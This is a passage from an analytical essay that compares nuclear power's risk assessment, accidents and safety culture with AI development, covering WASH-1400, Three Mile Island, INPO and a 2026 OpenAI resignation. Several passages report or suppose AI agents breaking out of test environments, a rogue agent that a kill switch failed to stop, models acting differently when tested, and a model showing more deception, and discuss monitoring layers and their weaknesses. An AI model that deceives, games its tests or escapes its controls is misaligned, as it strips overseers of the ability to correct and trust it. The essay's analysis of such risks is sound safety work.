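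It is also unclear how wrong Rutherford was. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the *Times* report, in which he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. That method does use far more energy than it yields. The post also describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release atomic energy and played the prospect down because he feared a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford hid his real forecast. But in the version that his biographer printed, Rutherford added that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale, which Dafoe and Russell can fairly call a mistake.

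Szilard's idea was less complete than the story suggests. He had realised that a large enough mass of some element could sustain a chain reaction if the element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but he knew of no such element. His first candidate, beryllium, was wrong, and an error in the published mass of helium had misled him. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium only at the end of 1938, and the first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea.

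Rutherford's mistake shows that something can be possible even when a leading expert dismisses it, which is a fair reply to the AI100 report's dismissal of superhuman robots. It can't show how often such dismissals are wrong, since people retell the story because he was wrong and don't retell the many dismissals that were right. For example, anyone who told Szilard in 1934 that beryllium would never sustain a chain reaction was correct. Estimating how often experts err would require a list of forecasts compiled by someone who didn't know the outcomes.

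The comparison gives better support to studying the risks of AI before the systems exist. When fission was discovered, Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, and he saw at once what it meant. But most of the patent he filed in 1934 described machinery that could not have worked, and early AI safety research may likewise turn out to be about the wrong kind of system.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a different lesson from the same history. It retells how the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. Rabi's point is about how to act on a probability, so it holds whether or not anyone is good at forecasting. The median in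 the AI Impacts survey is also 10 percent, but physicists could soon test Fermi's estimate in a laboratory, while nobody has an experiment that would settle the AI figure.

### What nuclear safety engineers do

Russell writes that accusing people who warn about AI of Luddism makes no more sense than accusing nuclear engineers of it "when they point out the need for control of the fission reaction". How far the comparison holds depends on what those engineers do.

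A power reactor splits uranium atoms, and the heat turns water into steam that drives a turbine. In an emergency, operators or automatic systems stop the reaction by pushing neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains that the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat after the shutdown, at first a few percent of the normal output. Unless something removes this decay heat, the fuel will eventually melt, at about 5,000 °F (2,800 °C). Plants therefore have several cooling systems, including emergency ones in case a pipe breaks and the ordinary cooling water escapes. An almost leaktight containment building surrounds the reactor, with water sprays and filters to trap radioactive material.

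Engineers call this arrangement *defence in depth*. It uses several protective layers so that no single failure causes an accident, and it works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once, such as a defect shared by a part and its spares. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) mentions a reactor in West Germany where a manufacturing defect had disabled the relays that should have shut it down.

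In 1966 American experts noticed that two layers of protection they had treated as separate were not independent. If the core of one of the large new reactors melted, it might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China. The physicist Alvin Weinberg recalled that engineers had until then counted on the containment to hold in every case. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

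General Electric, which built reactors, wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that the containment would matter less. Clifford Beck, an adviser to the regulator, replied that the company undervalued lines of defence "which differ in nature and in objective". The regulator's 1967 draft design rules nevertheless required less of the containment, and more of the cooling and power systems, than the 1965 draft had.

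Everyone in this argument wanted nuclear power to succeed, so Russell is right about the role. But many people in the industry did treat safety analysis as an attack. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, estimated that the worst accident would kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. A later head of the commission called the study an "albatross around our necks". A 1965 update gave higher figures because reactors had grown, and the commission kept it from the public until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. When the commission's staff proposed a new study, Commissioner James Ramey said that if it showed even one death, "I'm against it". Chauncey Starr, a dean of engineering in Los Angeles, complained that excessive caution was breeding "nuclear hypochondriacs". Some AI researchers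 who raise concerns about risk have likewise been called alarmists.

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thinks it is inappropriate to draw attention to the risks of AI because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will remove the serious ones. Russell replies that safety engineering consists of such warnings, and Wellock's account supports him. A few people found the weak points of American reactors by looking for them, against the wishes of some of their superiors.

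### The 1975 estimate

*Probabilistic risk assessment* means estimating how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of parts, people and procedures. An analyst starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and draws an event tree, which branches according to whether each protective system works or fails. To find the chance that a system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the valves, pumps, power supplies and human errors that could cause it. Engineers have failure records for valves and pumps, so they can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

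An example with invented figures shows how the arithmetic works and how it can mislead when failures are not independent. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and each of two backup pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and a broken pipe leads to a melted core once in 10 million reactor-years. If the pumps also share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, a melted core becomes about eleven times as likely, or roughly once in 900,000 reactor-years. Adding a third pump on the same supply would improve that only to about once in a million reactor-years.

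Before anyone could do this for a whole reactor, the estimates were little more than guesses. For the 1957 study the AEC polled experts, who put the chance of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the 1960s one contractor calculated that there would be a major accident every 500 years of operation, and another method gave odds of between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion. Later, General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed were less than one in 400 trillion. Outside experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

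In 1972 the AEC chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a full assessment. It took three years, involved some 60 people and cost about $4 million. It came out in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, so 100 reactors would have one chance in 200 of a melt each year. They said their accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five. They expected most melts to kill nobody, because the containment would hold long enough to trap much of the radioactive material. They estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor-year.

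The meltdown estimate surprised even Rasmussen. His team's figure was 50 times higher than the one-in-a-million chance that people in the industry had long repeated. The team also found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the total risk than the sudden rupture of a huge pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

Critics attacked the study fiercely, and with some reason. Ramey had wanted a comparison with everyday risks for publicity, and the executive summary equated the yearly chance of 100 reactors causing 1,000 deaths with that of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city. These comparisons put a highly uncertain calculation beside well-measured risks such as air crashes. Wellock also lists gaps in the data, errors in the calculations and too little peer review. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation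 from the AEC, partly rejected the study.

### How surprising Three Mile Island was

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactive material escaped.

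The accident at Three Mile Island was of a kind that Rasmussen's team had ranked high, a small leak made worse by human error. Whether it also counts against their estimate depends on how long American reactors had been running. The study gives about 200 reactor-years by 1975, when about 50 plants were operating. By late 1979 there were 72 plants besides Three Mile Island, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. About 60 plants running for the three and a half years in between would add 210 reactor-years, for a total of a little over 400.

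At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, 400 reactor-years should produce 0.02 melts on average. If melts occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. The answer changes a great deal with the assumed rate:

| Assumed rate of core melts | Expected number in 400 reactor-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000,000 (the industry's old figure) | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
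| One in 100,000 (five times below the study's estimate) | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| One in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 0.02 | 2% |
| One in 4,000 (five times above it) | 0.1 | 9.5% |

One-in-fifty events do happen, but the accident is some evidence that the true rate was higher than Rasmussen's team thought. An observer who had given equal credit to rates of one in 20,000 and one in 4,000 should then have favoured the higher rate by between four and five to one. The same observer should have favoured the study's estimate over the one-in-a-million figure by about 50 to one.

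The calculation also slightly favors the critics, because it counts only the years up to the accident. American utilities have since run roughly a hundred reactors for over four decades without another core melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt over the whole period of nearly 5,000 reactor-years is about one in five. But operators changed their plants and training after 1979, so the later years do not show how safe the earlier plants were.

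*WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study, compared the study's core-melt estimate with the records of American commercial reactors, then added similar reactors worldwide, and then the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the estimate "cannot be an underestimation". That conclusion is too strong, because there were too few accidents to determine such a low rate precisely, and the additional years of operation are relevant only if foreign and naval reactors are about as likely to melt as American commercial ones.

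In a passage that Physics Today quotes, President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, called operator action the major factor, but traced it to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Given these problems, the commissioners wrote, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". That conclusion seems at odds with a 2% chance. The commissioners may well have been right about the plants as people actually ran them, and a fault tree reflects such weaknesses only if the analyst knows about them and includes them.

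The useful part of the 1975 study for AI researchers is its ranking of weak points, which held up much better than the study's publicity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses the method this way, combining the calculated probabilities with engineers' judgement. The surveys of AI researchers are closer to the expert poll of 1957. They produce a headline number without breaking it down by type of failure, so nobody can tell which failure contributes most to it or what would reduce it. The nuclear experts' preferred estimate was much too low, but that doesn't show whether the AI figure is too low or too high.

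### Whether accidents cost the industry its growth

Russell's appeal to self-interest rests on what happened to nuclear power after its three best-known accidents. The second, after Three Mile Island, was at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. During a safety test with several protective systems switched off, the operators lost control of the fission reaction, and the reactor, which had no Western-style containment building, exploded. At Fukushima in Japan, in March 2011, the reactors shut down correctly when an earthquake struck, but the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Three cores melted because a single wave had disabled equipment that was supposed to be redundant.

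Russell notes that Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and that Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced that they would too. He also says that from 1991 to 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl.

Russell's figure shows a collapse, but not that accidents caused it. A nuclear plant can easily take ten years to plan and build, so most of the plants that opened in the mid-1980s were ones utilities had ordered in the early 1970s, when enthusiasm was highest. Russell is therefore comparing later decades with a peak, and that peak came after Three Mile Island because plants already under construction kept opening. His figure is also for net capacity, so it falls when old plants close as well as when nobody builds new ones.

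In the United States, the largest market, reactor orders fell too early for the first of these accidents, in 1979, to have caused the drop. American utilities ordered several dozen reactors in 1973 and 1974 but only a handful a year from 1975 to 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. Wellock adds that public support for nuclear power eroded throughout the 1970s, so fear may have contributed even before the first major accident.

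The accidents did make things worse. They ended programmes in some countries, and the safety requirements that regulators added after Three Mile Island made plants more expensive and slower to build. But much of the effect depended on politics. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. A fair version of Russell's claim is that accidents can do lasting damage to an industry, especially one already struggling with costs. AI companies in 2026 are in the opposite situation, with plenty of money coming from customers and investors, and nobody knows how much a serious accident would slow them down.

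The prospect of large damage may not make companies careful. The managers who gain from an early launch may have left by the time an accident happens. Self-interest can also lead to concealment, as when the AEC withheld the 1965 figures because it wanted nuclear power to grow. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure at Boeing. Crashes are ruinous for an aircraft maker, yet business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX. Fatal accidents followed, and airlines could not fly the aircraft for well over a year.

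A company's interests are also different from its industry's. Three Mile Island hurt every American utility, including those with excellent plants. A company that cuts corners on safety keeps the whole advantage of being first but shares the loss from an accident with its competitors. American utilities understood this after 1979 and founded INPO, a body that inspects its members' plants. So Russell's appeal to self-interest is a better argument for shared rules than for trusting each company to manage safety on its own.

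### Where reactors and AI systems differ

#### Knowledge of how the system works

Physicists understood fission well when they built power reactors, but nobody understands in comparable detail why a large AI model produces one output rather than another. Kroll and colleagues think people make too much of this difference. They reject the idea that AI is so unlike other technologies that engineers must invent safety from scratch, and argue that some people knew beforehand about the hazards behind Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other disasters but failed to act. They want developers to analyse the whole system, including the people who run the model and the pressures on them, because an accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

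Researchers do not need to understand a model's internal workings to see that it should not have certain passwords, but they need to know more to build a fault tree. In the 1960s Hanauer doubted that probabilities could yet be trusted for reactors, because analysts could not be sure that they had considered every way of failing, that their models matched real failures, or that they had enough data. All of these doubts apply more strongly to AI. For example, nobody can list the ways a model with internet access might misbehave, as an engineer can for a valve's failures.

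The method can still help with the safeguards around the model. A developer could take an agent's attempt to leave its test environment as the starting event, then estimate how often the network barrier holds, how often the monitoring software raises an alarm and how often a person responds in time. The developer can test each of these, but would still not know how often the agent will make the attempt or how clever the attempt will be.

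#### Systems that adapt to their tests

Passing a test can be weaker evidence of later behavior for an AI model than for a valve. A valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers who train a model until it passes a test may also have taught it only to pass that test.

Nuclear safety offers some precedent for dealing with a threat that adapts. Plant staff can adapt to inspections, but the closer precedent comes from security, where guards have to plan for saboteurs who look for the weakest layer of protection and may attack several layers together. Multiplying the failure rates of two pumps to estimate the chance that both fail assumes that the failures are independent, and a saboteur could disable both. The same caution applies when a developer uses one AI model to watch another. If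 both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same problems, and the second layer would then add much less protection than it appears to.

#### Copies

A model is a file, so anyone who steals it can run it elsewhere, whereas a molten reactor core stays more or less in place even though its fallout spreads. A flaw in a model is also present in every copy from the start. The West German relays shared a defect in the same way, but on a far smaller scale.

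One advantage of copying is that a developer who controls all the copies of a model can repair them in a day, whereas nuclear operators must refit their plants one at a time. The developer cannot do this for copies that have been stolen or released for anyone to download.

Copying also complicates the statistics. A million copies of a model accumulate operating hours very quickly, so common faults show up early. But the copies are not independent in the way separate reactors roughly are, and a million uneventful hours on ordinary tasks reveal little about a situation none of the copies has met. The count of operating hours also starts again with each new model, whereas Rasmussen's team could reasonably expect next year's reactors to resemble this year's.

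#### Permission before operation

Nuclear plants need a licence before they can operate, and risk analysis starts well before that. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, the safety report for a reactor design in Britain, describes using risk assessment during the design work, with the result stated as a frequency of core damage per reactor per year and checked against set objectives. The voluntary accord that American AI companies signed in September 2026 sets no comparable number.

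Unlike the others, this difference comes from law, not technology, so governments could remove it. But licensing alone would not be enough. Three Mile Island had a licence, and the Kemeny commission blamed federal regulators as well as the builders, managers and operators. Congress had already broken up the AEC in 1974 after years of complaints that an agency promoting nuclear power could not be trusted to regulate it. An AI company that judges the safety of its own products has the same conflict of interest.

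#### Engineers who doubt extinction and still want assurance

Some of the people who most want nuclear standards for AI are critical of talk about extinction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, told *WIRED* that people often discuss extinction risk without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, which reported her remarks, quotes her warning that using current AI models to operate nuclear systems would introduce an extremely unsafe component and could cause catastrophic failures. Kroll and colleagues also reject the "existential risk" framing, because they think it draws attention away from systems already in use.

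Khlaaf is right that the extinction estimates have little engineering behind them. But the lack of a reliable estimate is not evidence of safety. In 1957 nobody could calculate the chance of a reactor disaster, and when Rasmussen's team later did the calculations, they found that a meltdown was more likely than the industry had assumed. Kroll and colleagues go too far when they set aside questions about systems that do not exist yet, since the British engineers calculated the risks of a reactor while they were still designing it.

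In nuclear licensing, whoever wants to run a plant bears the burden of proving that it is safe. If AI developers had to meet that standard, Khlaaf's demand for quantifiable evidence would apply first to their own claims that a system is safe. A developer could accept that demand without taking any view on extinction risk.

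## Building a safety culture in an AI laboratory

Steven Pinker's confidence that a "culture of safety" will keep AI safe is justified only if AI laboratories have such a culture. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in steps, test before use and keep adjusting. In support, he cites Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers just say they build bridges, not bridges that stay up. Russell replied in 2019 that advanced societies had also produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming, and that a culture of safety depends on the warnings Pinker objects to.

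Most bridges stay up, and building codes, outside inspectors and engineers who are liable for the drawings they sign have more to do with that than the general attitudes of rich countries. A new industry doesn't acquire these safeguards by hiring people from an advanced society. Pinker therefore needs evidence about particular workplaces to support his argument.

### What the term means

The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its 1986 report on Chernobyl but did not define it. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991), which nuclear engineers call INSAG-4, defines it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

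INSAG-4 sets out duties for people at every level of an organization. Those who set policy have to commit in writing to putting safety first, and fund that commitment. Managers have to make clear who is responsible for what, and reward and correct staff accordingly. Individual workers need a "questioning attitude", which means asking before they start a job whether they understand it, what could go wrong and what they would do if it did.

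INSAG at first put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators. In 1992 it revised its account, giving more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture among designers, managers and regulators. An AI laboratory would repeat the mistake of the first account if it trained its test engineers to be careful while the executives who set launch dates carried on as before.

### Practices that make it work

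People hide their mistakes if they could be fired for admitting them. Aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their own errors and near misses, and NASA removes the names before anyone else reads the reports. The FAA will usually not punish a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In an AI laboratory, an engineer who gave an agent wider network access than a test required should be able to report it to somebody who has no say in promotions.

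Workers also need the authority to stop work they think is dangerous. On an American aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can halt landings. The rule works only if nobody is punished for a false alarm, since people who expect a reprimand will wait until they are certain. A training run is in one respect easier to stop than a reactor, because engineers save copies of the model as they go and can resume from the last one, though the commercial pressure to keep going may be just as strong.

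Independent review means that the people who judge whether a system is safe do not answer to the people whose deadline depends on the judgement. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows why this matters. Some engineers knew before the launch that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Kroll and colleagues draw on, called this the "normalization of deviance". Staff who watch AI agents could also come to accept alarming actions if several in a row turn out to be harmless.

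Drills reveal faults that people miss when they review written plans. American reactor operators use full-size replicas of control rooms to rehearse accidents that none of them has experienced. A laboratory could rehearse and time cutting off an agent, revoking its passwords and finding every copy of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, a "kill switch" recently failed to stop a rogue OpenAI agent. A realistic drill might have exposed that fault earlier.

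#### Peer inspection through INPO

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends a team to each plant every couple of years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, reads the procedures and watches crews at work. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps its reports confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Competitors accepted this because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. Joseph Rees made this point in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

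Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Senior managers left only after that, with INPO pressing the owner's board. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's teams and the federal inspectors had both missed it.

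Competition between developers would be a problem for an AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that the original did not face. Most American utilities had a local monopoly when INPO was founded in 1979, so their engineers could show everything to visitors from other companies without losing customers. Frontier AI developers sell to the same customers and compete for the same staff. They would have to either let competitors' experts watch their most secret work or train inspectors who work for none of them. If the inspectors' grades were confidential, as INPO's are, the public would also have nothing to check.

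### High-reliability organisations and their critics

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. They found that orders came down the hierarchy in quiet periods, but when problems arose, whoever knew most about them made the decisions, whatever their rank.

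Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. They describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on an aircraft carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted planes already in the air to bases ashore while the crew searched. The next day they commended the sailor in a ceremony on deck, although his carelessness had caused the disruption.

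The sociologist Charles Perrow had already given reasons for doubt in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought some accidents were unavoidable, however good the staff, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where trouble spreads faster than people can intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. Sagan showed that added safeguards can create new dangers. In 1968 a bomber monitoring the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland crashed nearby with hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack. An AI model that monitors other models, and needs access to everything they do, can also create new dangers.

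The research is also limited because the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good safety records, so it could not tell how many others had the same habits but still had accidents. Carrier crews had been landing aircraft in much the same way for decades and knew what normal operation looked like, whereas staff at a frontier developer get a new model every few months and have less time to learn what is normal for it.

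Kroll and colleagues agree with Perrow on the main point, that safety depends on the whole system and that organisations can improve it but never solve it. They object to "symbolic compliance" and to "risk-reduction rituals", such as model audits and documentation, that people perform without evidence that they make anything safer. By the same reasoning, a laboratory can't create a safety culture by adding a reporting form and a stop-work rule while staff are still always rushed and managers still don't want to hear bad news.

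Good intentions are not enough. Kroll and colleagues discuss a health-care model that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers were worried about bias, but they missed the flaw in measuring how ill people were by how much their care had cost. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs.

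The weakness of the systems view is that it offers few specific actions for managers. Kroll and colleagues do make practical suggestions, including senior posts for safety staff, traceable decisions, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who criticise everything. But these are also single practices, and a laboratory could adopt them as rituals. A company can guard against this by writing down beforehand which failure each practice should prevent, then checking whether it has.

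### Learning from use, or assurance before release

*Iterative deployment* means releasing systems in stages and correcting the problems that use reveals. The opposite approach, assurance before release, requires a developer to first make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How much a laboratory relies on each approach affects much of its culture.

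OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in a March 2025 post, the central passage of which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. If it did, developers could only rehearse for that moment, and they would treat existing systems with more caution than their power seemed to justify. OpenAI gave its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 as an example of this approach. It had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers can best make each new system safe by learning from the one already in use. Gradual release would also give society time to adapt and let people benefit sooner.

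Much of the argument for releasing AI systems and learning from their failures is sensible. No test team can imagine everything that millions of users will try, and a fault in a weak system can teach a company something while doing little harm. But the argument works only if people can recover from each failure, and if what a company learns from one model still holds for the next.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2's release gives him some support, since OpenAI was already deploying iteratively, but more cautiously, when it released progressively larger versions of the model during 2019 and the full one that November. His complaint about evidence matters more. On his reading,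 OpenAI had reversed the burden of proof that applies in nuclear licensing, so that critics would have to prove a model is dangerous.

#### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* in The Indian Express, he spent three and a half years at the company, oversaw safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to launch.

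Robinson regards iterative deployment as a polite name for trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted from TechCrunch in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He adds that the failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable, citing the breach of Hugging Face in July. He blames a culture that "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", in words quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, rather than careless individuals. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues are "smart, work hard, and try to make good choices".

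Robinson wants laboratories to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that an inevitable human error does not lead to disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports this comparison and his view that a major loss of control would do far more harm than a single meltdown. He asks AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also says that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking".

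The second request goes much further than the first. A company can hire safety engineers from airlines this year, but nobody knows when the new science will arrive. Until it does, Robinson's position amounts to a halt on significantly more capable systems, although headlines about nuclear-style safeguards make it sound like a call for better procedures. Nuclear engineers cannot supply that science either, because reactors don't adapt to their tests.

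"Guarantees" is too strong as a general claim about learning from failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson oversaw, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and it approaches certainty as launches continue. But if the lessons of each launch halve the risk at the next, the chance over all 12 is just under 10% and hardly rises afterwards. Iterative deployment is defensible if a company learns faster than its systems become dangerous, and Robinson thinks OpenAI does not. The incidents of 2026 fit his view, though companies may also have been looking harder for failures and disclosing more of them.

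His comparison is also awkward because nuclear power and aviation got their rules largely by trial and error. Kroll and colleagues cite a saying in aviation that "checklists are written in blood". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give reasons why AI developers may not be able to learn in the same way. Some harms could be irreversible or worldwide, capabilities can improve before safeguards exist, systems may hide what they can do, and competition rewards speed. Only the competition is familiar from other industries, and together these reasons make a good case for assurance wherever a single failure could make recovery impossible. They have less force for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the company can correct the fault soon afterwards.

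#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company does not let its models become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it interrupts training or delays a release if it has to slow down. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he also said the company was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

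On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and had shown more deception. Assurance before release worked as intended, at considerable commercial cost, and Robinson's description of the company does not easily account for that. The rest of the statement fits his description rather well, because OpenAI was strengthening its test environments after agents had already broken out of them.

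The July breach also shows that this debate usually overlooks the risks of internal use. It happened during a test before release, so requiring a company to prove a model safe before the public can use it would not have prevented the breach. A laboratory needs some assurance before it gives a model tools and a network connection for internal work.

Robinson's account of the culture is still one person's testimony. He engaged a public relations firm, as Voice of Sikkim notes, but maintains that the decision to speak out was his own. OpenAI itself disclosed several of the incidents he relies on, but his description of the company's habits of mind rests on his word. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported a similar, earlier complaint by Jan Leike, who had led the company's alignment work. Neither the people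 who resign nor those who stay are a representative sample of a workforce, so an anonymous survey of all staff, run by outsiders, would be much better evidence than testimony from either group.

### What companies have put in writing

Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded the supporting quotations and their reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

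They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Culture is part of risk governance, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median company scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, a post that only Anthropic described in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. Yet governance is also where companies could improve most by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because other industries have already worked out how to govern risk, while some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so,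 Robinson's call for outside expertise is easiest to meet in governance, and companies cannot blame weak governance on a lack of science.

Most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, which may encourage companies to avoid firm commitments.

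These grades have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Written commitments may not match practice, the criteria reward having a commitment more than how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by one of the report's authors, so a low score partly reflects how far a laboratory differs from SaferAI's idea of good risk management. Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A laboratory would score well with a good document that nobody follows, and badly with a thin one even if its habits were excellent. Robinson helped write OpenAI's framework and still concluded that the culture around it was broken.

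### Signs of a real culture

INSAG-4 says that attitudes cannot be seen but their effects can, and it ends with a long list of questions for an assessor to ask an organisation. A similar approach would work for AI laboratories.

The number of near misses that staff report is a good first measure of a laboratory's safety culture, though people tend to mistake a low number for a good sign. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents and records no near misses almost certainly has staff who don't notice them or don't dare to report them. A healthy record contains many small reports, including some from people describing their own mistakes, and shows when each fault was fixed. What later happened to the people who reported also matters.

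Decisions to stop work are also evidence of a laboratory's safety culture. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's leadership can hold back a model, but not whether an engineer on the night shift could have paused the training run. The best evidence that junior staff can do this would be a case in which one of them stopped work, turned out to be wrong and kept their standing.

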